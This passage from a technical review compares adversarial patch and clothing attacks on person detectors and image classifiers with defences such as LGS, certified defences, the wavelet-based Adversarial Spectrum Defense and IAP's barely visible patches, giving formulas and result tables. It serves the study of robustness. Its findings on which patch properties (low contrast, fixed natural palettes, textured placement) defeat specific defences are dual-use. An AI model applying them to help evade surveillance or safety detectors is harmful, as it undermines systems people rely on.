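The videos and renderings differ in other ways, but the undefended detector did badly on both. The results in the first column also contradict the simple expectation that natural-looking patterns are better at escaping defences. LGS almost completely neutralised the AdvCaT camouflage but had no real effect on AdvTexture clothes (AP 0.4), which are not designed to look natural. LGS may have detected the crisp borders between AdvCaT's flat colours.

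Certified defences prove that no patches within stated limits on size and number can succeed, whatever they look like. The re-evaluation tested two certified defences on T-SEA patches against YOLOv3. The detector's AP was about 69 with these defences, compared with 87 with NutNet and 32 without a defence.

### Adversarial Spectrum Defense

Zhang and colleagues designed their own defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), with adaptive attackers in mind. It uses a wavelet transform, which separates coarse and fine detail as the cosine transform does but also records where in the image the detail lies. Their version, the Haar wavelet, needs only averages and differences. For a block of four pixels with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, it computes

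$$A=\tfrac12(a+b+c+d),\quad D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

$A$ is twice the block's average. The other three numbers are the differences between right and left, between bottom and top, and between the two diagonals. The values of $A$ form a picture half as wide and half as high, and the program applies the same step to it. The differences from the first step form band 1, the finest, and those from the next step form band 2. Band 6 holds the differences between areas 32 pixels wide.

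The table gives the strength of each band, $\sqrt{(D^h)^2+(D^v)^2+(D^d)^2}$, for the patterns on the 4 × 4 grid.

| Pattern | Band 1 | Band 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 1 | 0 |
| Step from black to white | 0 | 2 |
| Even ramp | 0.33 | 1.33 |

Zhang and colleagues made five patches with AdvPatch, the method of Thys and colleagues, and five with AdvTexture, all against Faster R-CNN. They compared these with 16 random regions of INRIA photographs. Both kinds of pattern were significantly stronger than the ordinary regions in each of the five finest bands, but in band 6 AdvPatch was about the same. Random regions are an easy comparison because many contain only wall or pavement, and a T-shirt with a bold printed picture would be a harder one.

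To mask a patch, ASD converts the image to grey and computes the strength at every position in every band. It averages each value with its eight neighbours and flags the position in band $i$ if the result exceeds

$$\theta_i=2^{i-1}\times0.17$$

The threshold doubles with each band because $A$ doubles the values each time. The program combines the flagged areas from all bands and blurs them in the original image. A harmless T-shirt with a bold pattern may also get blurred, but the detector can still find its wearer.

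A pattern falls into finer bands as its wearer moves away, so ASD runs the detector four times and merges the resulting boxes. The first run uses no masking, and the other three mask with the finest one, two and three bands. By default ASD ignores bands 4 and 5 because coarse bands can include the outline of the person, although the patches stood out there too. Adding band 4 raised AP against AdvPatch only from 88.0 to 88.5, but AdvPatch is rich in fine detail, so this does not show whether the coarser bands would matter for a smooth pattern.

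A pattern with low enough contrast stays below every threshold, so ASD passes the masked image to a detector adversarially trained on changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the strength in band $i$ is at most $2^i\epsilon$. From this they conclude that a pattern with weak bands must change the pixels only slightly, and that the training therefore covers it.

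The proof does not support this conclusion, because it runs in the opposite direction. A plain blue panel has a strength of zero in every band except at its edges, yet it can change every pixel it covers by a large amount. The same is true of a very gradual change of colour. The proof leaves open the case of smooth patterns, so the evidence for the combined defence has to come from experiments.

Zhang and colleagues adapted AdvPatch to ASD in three ways, by optimising through the defence, penalising the wavelet strengths or limiting the patch's contrast. Limiting the contrast was the most effective against ASD without adversarial training, reducing AP to 58.8. An ordinary AdvPatch reduced the undefended detector's AP to 37.0, so keeping the contrast low made the patch about 22 points weaker. With adversarial training added, none of the three attacks reduced AP below 88.0.

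Attacks that cover all the clothing were more effective. The table gives the AP of three adversarially trained detectors against AdvTexture and AdvCaT, with each attack adapted to the defence.

| Detector | Pattern | No further defence | With LGS | With ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | AdvTexture | 29.1 | 44.6 | 70.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | AdvCaT | 39.6 | 44.1 | 54.6 |
| FCOS | AdvTexture | 30.1 | 44.0 | 66.6 |
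| FCOS | AdvCaT | 18.3 | 23.6 | 31.8 |
| YOLOv8 | AdvTexture | 57.4 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| YOLOv8 | AdvCaT | 51.4 | 60.4 | 53.1 |

ASD added 10 to 41 points against AdvTexture but only 2 to 15 against AdvCaT's camouflage, and on YOLOv8 LGS did better than ASD against AdvCaT. This comparison is the best evidence here that a natural-looking pattern can weaken a frequency-based defence. Zhang and colleagues note that AdvCaT's fixed palette limits its wavelet strengths. Without adversarial training, ASD kept Faster R-CNN's AP at only 15.9 against AdvTexture and 4.7 against AdvCaT.

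The test on natural-looking patches is less informative. Zhang and colleagues took five finished patches, made for particular detectors with the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch method, and measured an AP of 89.6 to 92.7 with the full defence. They did not adapt these patches to ASD or report the same detector's AP on them without ASD, so the result doesn't show how much ASD contributed.

The physical result has a similar limit. The full defence reached an AP of 100 on the videos of AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, but adversarial training alone reached 99 and 100. The clothes came from earlier work, and nobody has printed a pattern made to defeat ASD.

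### Patches hidden in the picture

*IAP*, whose patches people rarely spotted in the study described earlier, takes a different approach from smooth or natural-looking patches. It alters one region of a particular photograph so slightly that the region still looks like the original. It relies on a simple model of human vision, in which people notice changes less in textured areas than in flat ones. Each pixel has a sensitivity $s$ that is high where its neighbours are similar. For an original region $x$ and an altered one $\hat x$ with $n$ pixels, the penalty is

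$$D=\frac1n\sum_{k}s_k\,|x_k-\hat x_k|$$

The method places the patch where the classifier is vulnerable and the human eye is insensitive to changes. It also scales each pixel's three colour values together, so that brightness changes more than hue.

The researchers designed patches covering 14% of each image to make ResNet-50 classify it as "toaster", then applied six defences. The table gives the share of images that still received that label. For comparison, it includes the patch of Brown and colleagues and a patch that could change each pixel by at most 16 out of 255.

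| Defence | Brown and colleagues | Change capped at 16 | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2.7% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Jedi | 46.8% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Hayes | 1.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

Even the faint patch with a simple cap got past most of the defences, so low contrast seems to account for much of IAP's success. The model of human vision made the largest difference against SAC. Jedi stopped the most IAP patches, perhaps because IAP favours textured areas, which already have high entropy.

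The researchers made these patches without using the defences, so this was not an adaptive evaluation. That matters less when the attack succeeds, because the weakness has already been shown, whereas a patch that fails may only need adjusting. *Jujutsu* (2021) had reported that its own adaptive attack succeeded only 4.9% of the time, compared with 99% without the defence. Its patches covered 7% of the image, half as much as IAP's, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, the gap shows how much an adaptive evaluation depends on which attack the defenders try.

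All six of these tests were digital. The physical test in *IAP* used printed patches on five kinds of object, with five photographs of each. The patches made the classifier give a wrong label, though not a chosen one, about 70% of the time. They started from a picture of a sticker and had to work in several positions, so they were more visible than the nearly invisible changes in the digital tests. *IAP* did not test any defence on the photographs.
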